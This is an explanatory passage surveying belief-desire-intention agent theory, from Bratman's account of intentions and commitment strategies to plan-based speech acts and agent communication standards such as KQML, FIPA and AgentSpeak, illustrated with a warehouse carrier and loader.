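A forecast that the pallet will arrive by noon expresses a belief, while a promise to bring it also expresses an intention. The carrier in Gmytrasiewicz's model makes a new choice at each step and stores no commitments. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people do commit to actions in advance, and that beliefs and desires alone can't explain how they then think and act. His theory became the philosophical basis of the BDI architecture.

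### What intentions do

Bratman is mainly interested in intentions about the future. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give the example of someone who decides in autumn to visit Paris the next spring. The decision settles whether to go, but leaves open the dates, the transport and the hotel. Over the next few months the traveller chooses a weekend, then the train rather than the plane, and eventually the seven o'clock train rather than the nine o'clock. The intention persists throughout, and the traveller keeps having to work out how to carry it out. It also rules options out, since a traveller who has chosen the train has no reason to compare flights. A desire to see Paris need not have these effects. In Bratman's terms, a desire is only a potential influence on conduct, whereas an intention controls it.

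In one of Bratman's examples, someone can stop at either of two bookshops after work, has time for only one, and likes them equally. Beliefs and desires don't favour either shop, so they can't amount to an intention to visit a particular one. People in this position pick one and then plan around it. A utility-based agent can also pick, using a rule for breaking ties. Once it sets off, it has a reason to continue, because the shop it chose is now closer. But if it picks the day before, the two shops are still tied the next morning, and the expected-utility rule gives it no reason to keep to its choice.

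Bratman uses two wartime cases to distinguish what people intend from what they merely expect. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will frighten the enemy into surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill them, for instance by finding out when they are in class. If he is considering a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he has to reject it or change his plan. Strategic Bomber can order the same troop movement because his plan works just as well if the school is empty.

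A utility-based agent could make the same choices as either bomber, since it could calculate that an evacuation would ruin one plan and not the other. The example helps show what an intention is, but it doesn't show that a utility-based agent needs one. The main argument that such an agent needs intentions is based on how long the calculations take.

### The argument from limited time

Bratman made this argument with two AI researchers. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, accept that maximising expected utility may be a plausible model of an agent with unlimited computing power. Their case against it as a model of real agents goes roughly as follows:

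1. A rational agent has to find means to its ends, and it has to weigh competing options.
2. Both take time, and harder problems take more of it.
3. While the agent is thinking, the world may change in ways that undermine the assumptions it is reasoning from.
4. An agent that weighed every option at every moment would therefore often act too late, or on outdated information. It needs a cheap way to keep most options out of its deliberation.
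5. The plans it has already adopted can do this. They give it specific problems to solve, and it can reject options that conflict with them.
6. This works only if the plans are fairly stable, because an agent that constantly reopened its plans would have to consider the rejected options after all.
7. The agent's knowledge is limited too, so it must sometimes reopen a plan when something unexpected happens.

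The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest, because plans are not the only possible filter. Pollack later called forming intentions "possibly one amongst many" such mechanisms, in a panel discussion by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*. A designer could instead give the agent a faster, rougher way of estimating utilities. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, reply that a faster calculation gives the world less time to change before it finishes, but the world can still change while the agent is acting on the result. They think the agent should usually reconsider only after significant changes, rather than after every change or not at all. To do that, it has to remember what it decided, and they call these stored decisions its intentions.

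In the 1988 design, options come from two sources. A means-end reasoner proposes ways of completing existing plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes responses to changes in the surroundings. A compatibility filter then checks each option against the agent's plans, and only the options that pass go on to deliberation. The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could just check for overlaps in time and place. They accept that a fast filter may be "leaky", letting through some incompatible options, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones.

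The plans are usually partial, which keeps the filter from blocking too much. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan merely to buy the book, since there may be another way to pay.

A filter override runs alongside the compatibility filter. It contains a list of conditions under which an incompatible option gets a hearing anyway, and the agent then weighs that option against its existing plan. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a repair robot that sets out to fix a computer display by replacing its picture tube and brings a new tube along. They describe six things that might happen when it arrives:

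| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result of deliberating | Was this the right call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Yes | Turning it up is far cheaper | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better | No, the gain is worth less than the time |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replacement is still best | No |
| A spare tube of another type, worse than Rosie's | No | Rosie would have kept its plan | Yes |
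| A slightly better spare, and the comparison is easy | No | Rosie would have switched | No |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would hold up important work | No | Rosie would have switched | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie fits a worse tube than the one it would have chosen if it had stopped to think. Bratman and colleagues do not count this against the design, because the better tube would not have been worth the extra deliberation. No setting of the override gets every case right. A more sensitive override makes Rosie waste more time on repairs like the second and third, while a less sensitive one makes it miss more chances like the fifth.

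They judge Rosie by weighing benefits against costs, so the designer is still trying to get the best result on average. The filter changes the design so that Rosie no longer tries to find the best action at every moment.

### Framing the problem

Expected-utility calculations also need a set of actions and uncertain facts as input. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, uses the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a man making an omelette. He has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. The calculation is easy because there are only three actions and one uncertain fact.

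Most decisions don't come in this form. Thomason estimates that even a moderately sized menu and wine list allow more than 400,000 different meals. A factory scheduler has to meet delivery dates, keep the machines busy and avoid disruption, and the sales and production managers may disagree about how much each matters. Thomason doubts that anyone could combine these aims into a single utility function. Somebody has to decide which options, facts and aims to include before the calculation can start, and this takes reasoning that can be done well or badly. Thomason complains that economists mostly assume this reasoning has already been done.

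Plans help to frame a decision by narrowing the options. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today can consider whether to borrow or buy it, instead of what to do with the day. But plans can leave out things that matter. In another of Thomason's examples, a man who hates lifts sets off to see his stockbroker and discovers that the office is on the 22nd floor. He has to recognise this as a reason to reconsider, although his plan never mentioned lifts. The framing problem is also less serious for a warehouse robot whose designer has listed its actions and the facts it needs, so it is a weaker argument for separate intentions in machines with narrow jobs than in people.

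### The BDI interpreter

Rao and Georgeff turned the theory into a program. Their interpreter has a queue of events in addition to the three stores of a BDI agent, and it repeats the same steps while the agent runs.

Suppose the carrier has already loaded the pallet and receives a request to take it to dock 3. It has two ready-made plans for deliveries. One uses aisle 4, which is shorter, and requires the aisle to be clear. The other uses aisle 6 and requires a battery charge of at least 30%. The carrier believes that both conditions hold. Its first three cycles might go like this:

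| Step | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate options from the event queue | The request triggers both plans | No new options | The failure of the first plan triggers the aisle 6 plan |
| Deliberate | Chooses aisle 4 | Nothing to decide | Chooses aisle 6 |
| Update intentions | Adds the aisle 4 plan | No change | Adds the aisle 6 plan |
| Execute the next action | Leaves the loading bay | Drives to aisle 4 | Turns towards aisle 6 |
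| Collect new external events | None | The camera shows a spill across aisle 4 | None |
| Drop what has succeeded | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Drop what has become impossible | Nothing | Drops the aisle 4 plan | Nothing |

In cycle 2, the carrier drops the plan but keeps the desire to have the pallet at dock 3, since it can still get there another way. Keeping this goal lets the carrier recover from the failure. When it finally unloads the pallet, it drops the desire and the remaining intention as successful. Georgeff points out in the panel discussion that a conventional program runs a task without any record of what the task is for, so it can recover from a failure only if a programmer has written instructions for that failure.

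If a request for a more valuable job had arrived in cycle 2, the interpreter would have generated an option for it in the next cycle. Whether the carrier would then have weighed that option or ignored it depends on how the designer wrote the procedures for generating options and deliberating. A store of intentions is therefore not enough to give an agent Bratman's filter. Pollack makes this point about the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), an early BDI system. Developers can use PRS to build agents that ignore options that conflict with their intentions, but the system does not require this.

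Rao and Georgeff describe the loop as an idealisation. It assumes that the agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which no program can compute in general. Their working systems store only simple facts about the present, with no "or" or "if", and use plans that people wrote in advance. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition and a body of steps.

### Three degrees of commitment

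How long should an agent keep an intention? Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three strategies, which share the form

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable[INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U *X*].

Here φ is what the agent wants to bring about, such as the pallet's being at dock 3. The symbol ◇ means "eventually", U means "until", "inevitable" means "in every possible future", and "optional" means "in at least one". The formula therefore means that an agent that intends φ to come about will keep this intention until *X* is true. The strategies differ only in *X*:

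| Strategy | *X* | A forklift crushes the pallet | The customer cancels the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | Keeps the intention | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) or not BEL(optional ◇φ) | May drop it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) or not GOAL(optional ◇φ) | May drop it | May drop it, if delivery is no longer a goal |

A blindly committed carrier drops its intention to deliver the pallet only when it believes the pallet is at the dock. A single-minded carrier can also drop the intention when it no longer believes that delivery is possible, and an open-minded carrier can also drop it when delivery is no longer among its goals. The carrier's strategy matters to the loader because it affects whether the carrier would abandon the delivery for a better job at eleven. An agent can also mix strategies, for example by being open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the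 means it has chosen.

Rao and Georgeff add the axiom that an agent eventually drops every intention, so that it can't put things off for ever. A blindly committed carrier can drop its intention to deliver a pallet only when it believes it has delivered it. With the added axiom, the carrier must therefore eventually believe this, even if the pallet is in pieces. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their proof never uses the axiom that agents act on their intentions, so the result would hold even for an agent that did nothing about them. They then prove a more useful theorem about single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and don't lose their beliefs as they do so.

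One agent in OASIS, an air traffic management system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, uses single-minded commitment. It works out the best landing order for incoming aircraft and keeps to it until all of them have landed or it no longer believes that the next aircraft can arrive on time. If the wind changes but every aircraft can still meet its slot, the agent does not recalculate the order, though classical decision theory would require it to. Rao and Georgeff do not recommend one commitment strategy for every agent. Later experiments found that the best strategy depends partly on how fast the world changes.

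### Intention as a persistent goal

The best-known formal definition of intention comes from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). In notation adapted from Meyer and colleagues, it has three parts:

AGoal φ = Pref Fφ ∧ Bel ¬φ

PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ [AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel G¬φ ∨ ψ)]

Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ Bel F ∃α Happ(α)φ

F means "at some future time" and G means "at all future times". Pref φ means that φ is true in all the futures the agent has chosen from those it believes possible. An agent has φ as an *achievement goal* if it prefers φ to be true at some future time and believes that φ is false now. The goal is *persistent* if the agent will keep it until it believes that φ is true, believes that φ will never be true, or has some other sufficient reason ψ to give it up. The agent *intends* φ if it has φ as a persistent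 goal and believes that some action α of its own will bring φ about.

The clause with ψ covers goals that serve other goals. Meyer and colleagues mention a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb over the wall. If another student then opens the door, the first can drop the plan, even though they haven't climbed the wall and still could.

This definition builds intention out of belief, preference, time and action, which Meyer and colleagues call surprising because Bratman had argued that intention can't be reduced to other attitudes. It also makes whether an agent has an intention now depend on what it does later. Suppose the carrier decides on a delivery and then abandons it an hour later for no reason. The definition implies that the carrier never intended the delivery, although we would ordinarily say that it did and then changed its mind. A system that had to check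 the definition directly would need information about the agent's future.

The requirement that the agent achieve the goal through its own action fits poorly with cooperation. The carrier may intend the truck to be loaded by one o'clock, although the loader will do the loading. Meyer and colleagues report an alternative by Sadek and Bretier, in which the agent need only trigger somebody else's action. This helped make intentions usable in theories of communication, where speakers often achieve their goals through what their hearers do.

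Persistence alone doesn't make an agent useful. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) imagine a household robot called Bobby. The first version abandons each errand when it receives a new one. The second keeps its commitments but leaves them to the last moment, and reaches the shop minutes after closing time. The third schedules its tasks but can't reschedule them, so it starts three hours of cleaning at noon and misses the two o'clock shopping trip that dinner depended on. Van Zee and colleagues therefore treat an intention as an action paired with a time, and require the agent to believe that it can carry out all its intended actions together. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recalls that a leading textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt to define intention "the road to hell", and describes the definition as still an open problem.

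### Worlds the agent believes in, wants and intends

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude, alongside belief and desire. Their logic represents each attitude by a set of possible worlds. Each world is a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. If the agent is unsure how things are, it has several *belief-accessible* worlds.

Suppose the carrier doesn't know whether aisle 4 is clear. It has one belief-accessible world in which the aisle is clear and another in which it is blocked. In both worlds it can deliver by aisle 6 or recharge, but it can deliver by aisle 4 only in the first. Removing the branches on which the pallet doesn't arrive gives a *goal-accessible* world for each of these. If the carrier has settled on aisle 6, removing the aisle 4 branch as well gives the *intention-accessible* worlds. An agent believes, has as a goal or intends whatever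 is true in all the worlds of the relevant set. Rao and Georgeff require every belief-accessible world to have a goal-accessible world that is a cut-down version of it, and every goal-accessible world to have an intention-accessible one in the same way. A route that is open in all the intention-accessible worlds is therefore open in all the belief-accessible worlds, so the carrier can't intend a route it believes is unavailable.

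Formal theories of this kind tend to imply that agents intend every effect they foresee. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but doesn't intend the pain, just as Strategic Bomber doesn't intend the children's deaths. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the futures an agent prefers are a selection from those it believes possible. If the patient is certain that the filling will hurt, every preferred future with a filling also has pain in it, so the patient "prefers" the pain. Cohen and Levesque don't count this as an intention because the goal need not persist. If the patient stops believing that the filling will hurt, the goal of being in pain can lapse while the goal of having the filling remains. Rao and Georgeff object that this doesn't help with a patient who never stops believing it.

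Their own logic doesn't require the reverse, so there may be extra goal-accessible worlds that match nothing the patient believes possible. In one of these, the dentist fills the tooth and it doesn't hurt. Pain therefore doesn't occur in every goal-accessible world, so it isn't a goal, and the same method keeps it from being an intention. The patient can still act on the belief that the filling will hurt, for example by deciding to bring a painkiller.

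This blocks the unwanted conclusion, but it explains less than Bratman's account. The logic allows a patient to intend the filling without the pain, but it would also allow Terror Bomber to intend the bombing without the deaths. Bratman's account distinguishes the two cases by whether the agent has to find means to the effect and would have to keep its other plans from preventing it.

### Can desire and belief do the same work?

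Some philosophers think Bratman was wrong to treat intention as a separate state. Michael Ridge, in *Humean Intentions* (1998), argues that intending to do something is roughly wanting to do it more than anything that conflicts with it, and wanting not to deliberate about it further. Neil Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013), holds that an intention to act is a desire for some end combined with a belief that the action would help bring it about. Desires direct people's attention towards what they want and ways of getting it, and Sinhababu uses effects like this to explain why people who intend something plan for it and tend to stick to it. If either is right, an agent needs only beliefs and desires to have intentions.

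Defenders of Bratman reply that intentions have to meet standards that desires don't. Someone who knows there is time for only one bookshop can reasonably want to visit both, but can't reasonably intend to. Intending to go also requires working out how to get there, which merely wanting to go doesn't. A reductionist might answer that these are standards for beliefs about means, since nobody who knows that two visits are incompatible can believe that making both would serve any purpose. This explains why it is unreasonable to intend both visits better than it explains the demand to find means, because a person can want something very much and believe it would be worthwhile without having decided to do it. The desire to stop deliberating in Ridge's account is meant to fill this gap.

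Ridge's proposal is easy to translate into a utility-based design. The designer assigns a utility penalty to reopening a question, and the agent reopens it only when the expected gain is larger than the penalty. But the agent has to estimate that gain for each new option, which limited agents don't have time to do. The compatibility filter saves this time by rejecting options that clash with a plan, without first estimating how good they are.

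## How belief-desire-intention systems were given speech acts

Bratman's theory describes an agent that plans, and a BDI system can do all its planning without communicating. Rao turned the design into a programming language, AgentSpeak, in 1996, but did not deal with communication between agents. Researchers who wanted such agents to talk mostly kept the planner and added utterances to the actions it could plan. This idea predates BDI systems, since Cohen and Perrault worked it out in *A Plan-based Theory of Speech Acts* (1979), eight years before Bratman's book appeared.

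### Utterances as steps in a plan

A classical planner represents each action as an operator that lists the action's preconditions and effects. To reach a goal, the planner looks for an operator that has the goal among its effects. It then treats any unmet preconditions as new goals, and continues until none are left unmet.

Cohen and Perrault give their operators "can do" and "want" preconditions. For John to move out of a room, he must be in it, and he must want to move. When the planner is planning its own actions, the want precondition is trivially true, because the action is already in its plan. When the planner needs John to act, it has to find something that will change what John wants. They define four operators for this, where S is the speaker, H the hearer, A an action and P a proposition:

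| Operator | Can-do preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| REQUEST(S, H, A) | S believes that H can do A, and that H believes this too | H believes that S believes that S wants H to do A |
| CAUSE-TO-WANT(S, H, A) | H believes that S believes that S wants H to do A | H believes that H wants to do A |
| INFORM(S, H, P) | S believes P | H believes that S believes P |
| CONVINCE(S, H, P) | H believes that S believes P | H believes P |

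REQUEST and INFORM also have the want precondition that S wants to perform them.

In their main example, a computer system and John are both in a room, and the system wants John outside. It plans backwards from the goal:

1. John would be outside if he moved out.
2. To move out, John has to be in the room, which he is, and has to want to move, which the system doesn't believe he does.
3. CAUSE-TO-WANT would make him want to, provided he believes that the system wants him to move.
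4. REQUEST would give him that belief. The system can use it, because it believes that John can move and that he knows he can.

The system then carries out the plan from the bottom up. It makes the request and expects that John will want to leave and then do so.

This plan accounts for several of the conditions on requesting that Searle listed in 1969. One is that it should not be obvious that the hearer will do the thing anyway. If the system had believed that John already wanted to leave, the want precondition in step 2 would have held and the planner would have stopped there. Another is that a sincere speaker wants the action done, and the system makes the request only because it wants John to move. Cohen and Perrault conclude that such conditions apply to purposeful action in general, so a planner doesn't need to store them as rules of language.

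The speaker's belief that P is a precondition of INFORM, rather than a reason to perform it. A planner with only this operator could therefore never plan a lie, whereas the speaker in Gmytrasiewicz's model can send a message it doesn't believe whenever doing so raises its expected utility.

Cohen and Perrault also identify a problem with their own definition of REQUEST. The system could have reached step 3 by telling John "I want you to leave", which is an INFORM about its own wants and produces the same belief in him. But a speaker who has said "I want you to do X" can later insist that he was only stating what he wanted. It is much harder to deny having tried to get someone to do X after asking them to do it. Defining a request by the belief it produces therefore leaves out part of what requesting is.

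### Requests without a request operator

Cohen and Levesque, who later defined intention as a persistent goal, wanted to do without special operators for speech acts. Earlier dialogue systems had always identified which act a user had performed before responding. Cohen and Levesque (1985) argue in *Speech Acts and Rationality* that this step was unnecessary because the systems' other rules already served its purpose. They derive requesting from a general theory of belief, goals and action.

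The only assumption they make about language in this derivation concerns sentences in the imperative mood. If x says "do *act*" to y, and both know that y is paying attention, the result is

BMB y x (GOAL x (BEL y (GOAL x (P-GOAL y (DONE y *act*))))).

BEL and GOAL stand for belief and goal, and P-GOAL for persistent goal. BMB y x *p* means that y believes that *p* is mutually believed by x and y, so that both believe it, both believe that both do, and so on. Suppose the loader tells the carrier, "Lower your forks." The formula then means that the carrier takes the following to be mutually believed: the loader's goal is for the carrier to think that the loader wants it to adopt lowering its forks as a persistent goal. The derivation removes these layers one at a time:

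| What follows | Why |
|---|---|
| They mutually believe that the loader wants the carrier to adopt the goal | The loader is sincere |
| They mutually believe that the loader wants the carrier to lower its forks eventually | An agent with a persistent goal within its competence achieves it or comes to think it impossible, and this act is never permanently impossible |
| The carrier adopts the goal | The carrier is helpful and has no conflicting goal |
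| The carrier eventually lowers its forks | The same principle about persistent goals |

(Strictly, the first two rows describe what the carrier believes to be mutual.) In their definition, a sincere agent wants someone to believe something only if it also wants that thing to be true. A helpful agent adopts as a persistent goal whatever it thinks the other wants it to do, unless this conflicts with its own goals.

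"Request" is then just a name for the first part of this chain. An agent can store that part as a shortcut, as a mathematician reuses a lemma, but it could respond correctly without classifying the utterance as a request.

The extra layers are useful when an assumption fails. "Go jump in the lake" is an imperative, but if both people know that the lake is freezing, they also know that the speaker doesn't want the hearer to jump. Because the assumption of sincerity fails, the inference stops at its first step, and the hearer does not take the remark as a request.

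This is the strongest case on the BDI side for treating speech as an extension. The theory needs only one fact about imperatives, and the rest applies equally to agents that never speak. But the proof that the carrier will lower its forks assumes the carrier is helpful. The theory doesn't explain why a carrier with its own work to do would adopt the loader's goals. In Gmytrasiewicz's model, the explanation would be what the carrier expects to gain.

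### Inferring the speaker's plan

Hearers often have to supply what a speaker leaves out. Cohen and Perrault mention a speaker with both arms full of groceries who says "The door". The hearer can see that the door is closed and that the speaker wants to be on the other side, so takes the words as a request to open it. Computer scientists call this kind of inference plan recognition, in which the hearer looks for a plan that would make the utterance a sensible step. Traum describes how James Allen and Perrault applied it to the question "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" Someone who asks this is probably planning to find out the departure time, so a helpful hearer gives the time instead of answering "yes".

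The hearer's reasoning depends on what it thinks the speaker believes, including what the speaker believes about the hearer. Theories based on mutual belief require infinitely many layers of these nested beliefs. Lee and Wilks, in *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts*, think this is unrealistic. When Lee examined recorded dialogues in an earlier study, no exchange seemed to need more than two levels. People made mistakes about what they had in common but quickly corrected them.

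Their program, ViewGen, therefore works out nested beliefs only when it needs them. It keeps each agent's beliefs, goals and intentions in separate compartments, which can contain further compartments for what that agent thinks about others. It assumes that other agents share its beliefs, such as that the world is round, unless it has evidence that they don't. It makes no such assumption about their goals. It also uses stereotypes. For example, if it believes John is a doctor, it ascribes to him medical knowledge and the goal of curing patients.

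ViewGen defines 20 types of speech act by their preconditions alone. To inform someone of P, a speaker must believe P and have the goal that the hearer believe P. To correct someone, the speaker must also believe that the hearer believes the opposite. ViewGen uses two general rules instead of listing the effects of each act. After an utterance, the hearer attributes the act's preconditions to the speaker, and the speaker assumes that the hearer has done so.

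Suppose the carrier informs the loader that aisle 4 is blocked, and the loader runs ViewGen:

| Stage | What the loader adds |
|---|---|
| It identifies an act of informing | The carrier believes that aisle 4 is blocked, and wants the loader to believe it |
| It considers accepting the belief | Aisle 4 is blocked, provided that the loader doesn't believe the opposite and considers the carrier trustworthy |
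| It looks for the carrier's plan | The carrier wants the aisle cleared so that it can make its delivery |

In the last stage, the loader collects the goals it could plausibly attribute to the carrier, for example from a stereotype of carriers. It then runs its planner as if it were the carrier, using what it thinks the carrier believes, and searches for a plan that leads from the utterance to one of those goals. In this example, the plan might be for the loader to learn of the blockage, clear it, and let the carrier through. If the loader finds such a plan, it attributes both the plan and its goals to the carrier.

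The loader uses the same planner for its own actions and for simulating the carrier's, so it doesn't need a separate faculty for understanding speech. But ViewGen's rules have no probabilities, so an agent is either trustworthy or not, while the loader in Gmytrasiewicz's model could put a 20% probability on the carrier being untrustworthy and revise it with each message. The carrier might also have mentioned the blockage to get the loader to go round by aisle 6. ViewGen could find a plan for either goal, but Lee and Wilks give no rule for weighing one against the other.

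### From theory to message standards

Designers of software agents can avoid much of this guesswork by labelling each message with the act it performs. American researchers developed the first practical language for such labelled messages, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), in the early 1990s. Its labels, called performatives, include "tell", "ask-if" and "achieve". An agent can route a message by its label without understanding the content.

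KQML initially had no precise account of what the labels meant. In 1994, Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin defined them in the style of Cohen and Perrault. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) reproduces their definitions. Before S tells R that X, S must believe X and must know that R wants to know whether S believes it. Afterwards, R knows that S believes X. Taken literally, these conditions would prevent the carrier from telling the loader that aisle 4 is blocked unless it knew that the loader wanted its opinion.

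Traum reports other complaints by Cohen and Levesque. Some of KQML's labels were vague, and "achieve" was really a request. KQML also had no commissives, the class of speech acts that includes promises, so the carrier could report its plans but couldn't commit itself to them.

By then, many multi-agent systems existed, but most had a single developer and contained only one type of agent, as Poslad notes in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) set out to make agents from different developers compatible. By January 2000, it had 56 members in 17 countries. One proposal it received, *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, put forward ARTIMIS, a system based on David Sadek's logic of rational interaction. ARTIMIS applied the same theory whether the other party was a person or a program.

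In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) defines each act by a feasibility precondition, which must hold for the sender to perform the act, and a rational effect, which is the sender's reason for performing it. The table gives FIPA's definition of "inform" and Sadek's definition of "request", which FIPA's version closely follows and Traum reproduces. The sender is i and the receiver is j:

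| Act | Feasibility precondition | Rational effect |
|---|---|---|
| inform(j, φ) | Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ) | Bⱼφ |
| request(j, a) | FP(a)[i\j] ∧ Bᵢ Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬Bᵢ PGⱼ Done(a) | Done(a) |

B stands for belief. Bifⱼφ means that agent j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but leans one way. An agent can inform another of φ if it believes φ and doesn't think the other already has a view about it. The rational effect is that the other comes to believe φ.

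In the definition of "request", FP(a)[i\j] is the part of the preconditions of action a that concerns the sender's own state of mind, and PG stands for persistent goal. The sender can request an action if this part holds, the sender believes the receiver would be the one to do the action, and the sender doesn't believe the receiver already has a persistent goal that the action be done. The rational effect is that the action has been done.

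If the carrier thinks the loader already leans one way about aisle 4, or believes the opposite of what the carrier believes, it should use "confirm" or "disconfirm" instead of "inform". Kibble objects that senders can't verify conditions about a receiver's state of mind. That is a serious problem for KQML's "tell", which requires the sender to *know* what the receiver wants. It is less serious for "inform", because a sender with no idea what the receiver thinks still meets the condition.

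FIPA's rational effects are what Austin called perlocutionary effects, and FIPA does not guarantee them. A receiver is entitled to conclude only that the sender intends the effect. According to FIPA, whether the receiver then believes φ depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. Kibble points out that this leaves out any independent evidence the receiver has, since an honest and normally reliable sender can still be wrong.

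FIPA's standards became widely used. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) lists JACK, JADE, Jadex and JaCaMo among the agent platforms that follow them. Developers seldom had to rely on the logic alone, because FIPA also provides interaction protocols, which are scripts for common exchanges such as a question and its answer. With a protocol, an agent picks from a short list of permitted replies instead of planning its side of the conversation from scratch. In a passage that Kibble quotes, FIPA warns that doing without protocols is "an extremely ambitious undertaking". This counts against the idea that planning by itself can organise a conversation in practice, even if planning explains why each message is worth sending.

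### What an AgentSpeak agent does with a message

Most of these definitions focus on the sender. Vieira and colleagues instead specify how a receiver written in AgentSpeak processes each message. Like Rao and Georgeff's working systems, such an agent stores simple facts, here called its belief base, and ready-made plans. At the start of each reasoning cycle, the agent takes one message from its mailbox and checks whether it is socially acceptable, using a function called SocAcc that the programmer supplies. If the message fails this test, the agent discards it. Otherwise the agent responds as follows:

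| Message | Change to beliefs | Change to goals | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell | Adds the content, with the sender's name as its source | None directly, but the new belief may trigger a plan | None |
| untell | Removes the sender as a source, and the belief too if no other source remains | None directly, but the removal may trigger a plan | None |
| achieve | None | Creates an event for the new goal, which may trigger a plan | None, unless a plan sends one |
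| ask-if | None | None | "Tell" if the content follows from its beliefs, "untell" if not |

An agent that asks a question suspends the intention it was pursuing until the answer arrives, and can work on other intentions in the meantime. A reply of "untell" means only that the content isn't among the beliefs of the agent that was asked, not that this agent believes it is false.

Vieira and colleagues illustrate the rules with three robots fighting a fire. A robot in a helicopter, r1, sees the fire spreading south, which triggers its plan to tell the commander. The commander adds the belief *spreading(south)[r1]*. This belief triggers the commander's plan to send the robot nearest the southern side an "achieve" message, asking it to take up a post there. That robot's SocAcc function would probably check the commander's rank. If the function accepts the message, the robot gets a new event and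 looks for a plan to handle it.

Trust affects this process at two points. SocAcc can reject a "tell" message from an unreliable source, or an "achieve" message from an agent with no authority over the receiver. Vieira and colleagues compare SocAcc to Cohen and Perrault's CAUSE-TO-WANT, since both connect what the speaker does with what it hopes to achieve. Because each belief is stored with its source, a plan can also require that a fact came from the agent's own camera or from a particular colleague, so the agent can record a rumour without acting on it.

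An AgentSpeak agent sends a message when it reaches a "send" step that a programmer put in its plan, rather than working out for itself that a message would be useful. Speaking is still a planned action, but the programmer has already done the reasoning about the hearer that Cohen and Perrault's planner did as it ran. This makes AgentSpeak quick and practical. In 2006, a team of four AgentSpeak "miners" and a leader won a programming competition by collecting gold, and Vieira and colleagues say the language's support for communication played an important part in building the team.

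### Checking a message from outside

In 1998, Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh each objected that definitions based on mental states, such as FIPA's, set requirements that no outsider can test. Suppose the carrier comes from another manufacturer and sends "inform: aisle 4 is blocked". Under FIPA's definition, the carrier has used the language correctly only if it believes this. The loader can look at the aisle, but that would show only whether the message was true. The carrier might also run on old software with a FIPA interface attached, and nobody has defined what it would mean for such software to believe anything.

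Vieira and colleagues reply that the problem arises from trying to define messages independently of any programming language. An AgentSpeak agent believes whatever follows from its belief base, so anyone with the program can check what the agent believes. They use this to prove that two agents with the same three short plans will eventually share a belief, meaning that each holds it and believes that the other does too. The proof assumes that messages arrive, that both agents accept them, and that no other plan interferes. Software tools can check some properties of AgentSpeak programs automatically.

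They acknowledge that the reply formally covers only AgentSpeak agents. It also requires access to the other agent's program, which a competing manufacturer might not give. So it answers the complaint that "belief" has no definition in software, but doesn't help a loader that can only observe what the carrier sends and does.

Whether this matters depends on what the definition is for. A loader deciding whether to avoid aisle 4 can estimate from past messages how often such reports are true, as Gmytrasiewicz's listener does, without verifying the carrier's beliefs. But someone deciding whether the carrier broke the rules needs a test that both sides can apply. Some researchers therefore define messages by the public commitments they create, as Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) do with a syntax compatible with FIPA's.

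### Success and the hearer's autonomy

The other main objection is about when a speech act succeeds. If a request succeeds only when the hearer complies, the speaker cannot control whether it succeeds, unless the hearer has no choice. Counting it as successful once the hearer understands it leaves the hearer free, but the account then no longer covers what the speaker was trying to achieve.

Cohen and Perrault chose the second option. Their REQUEST succeeds when the hearer believes that the speaker wants the action done, and a separate operator, CAUSE-TO-WANT, makes the hearer want to do it. But in their model, that belief is enough to make the hearer want to do it, which they admit trivialises persuasion.

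Kibble argues that even the modest version goes too far. He takes up Wooldridge's paradox that if an agent has complete control over its own mental state, nothing anyone says can affect it. Wooldridge answers that a speaker can at best convince such an agent that the speaker believes something. Kibble replies that this would also change the hearer's mental state, so an autonomous agent could equally refuse it. By this standard, the effects of both INFORM and REQUEST violate the hearer's autonomy.

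This seems too strict a requirement for autonomy. A camera image of a spill also changes the loader's beliefs without its permission, and nobody thinks a camera makes the loader less autonomous. Autonomy depends on whether the loader's own rules determine what it does with the information. In Gmytrasiewicz's model, the speaker can't set the hearer's beliefs, and in AgentSpeak, the hearer's SocAcc function determines whether the hearer processes a message at all.

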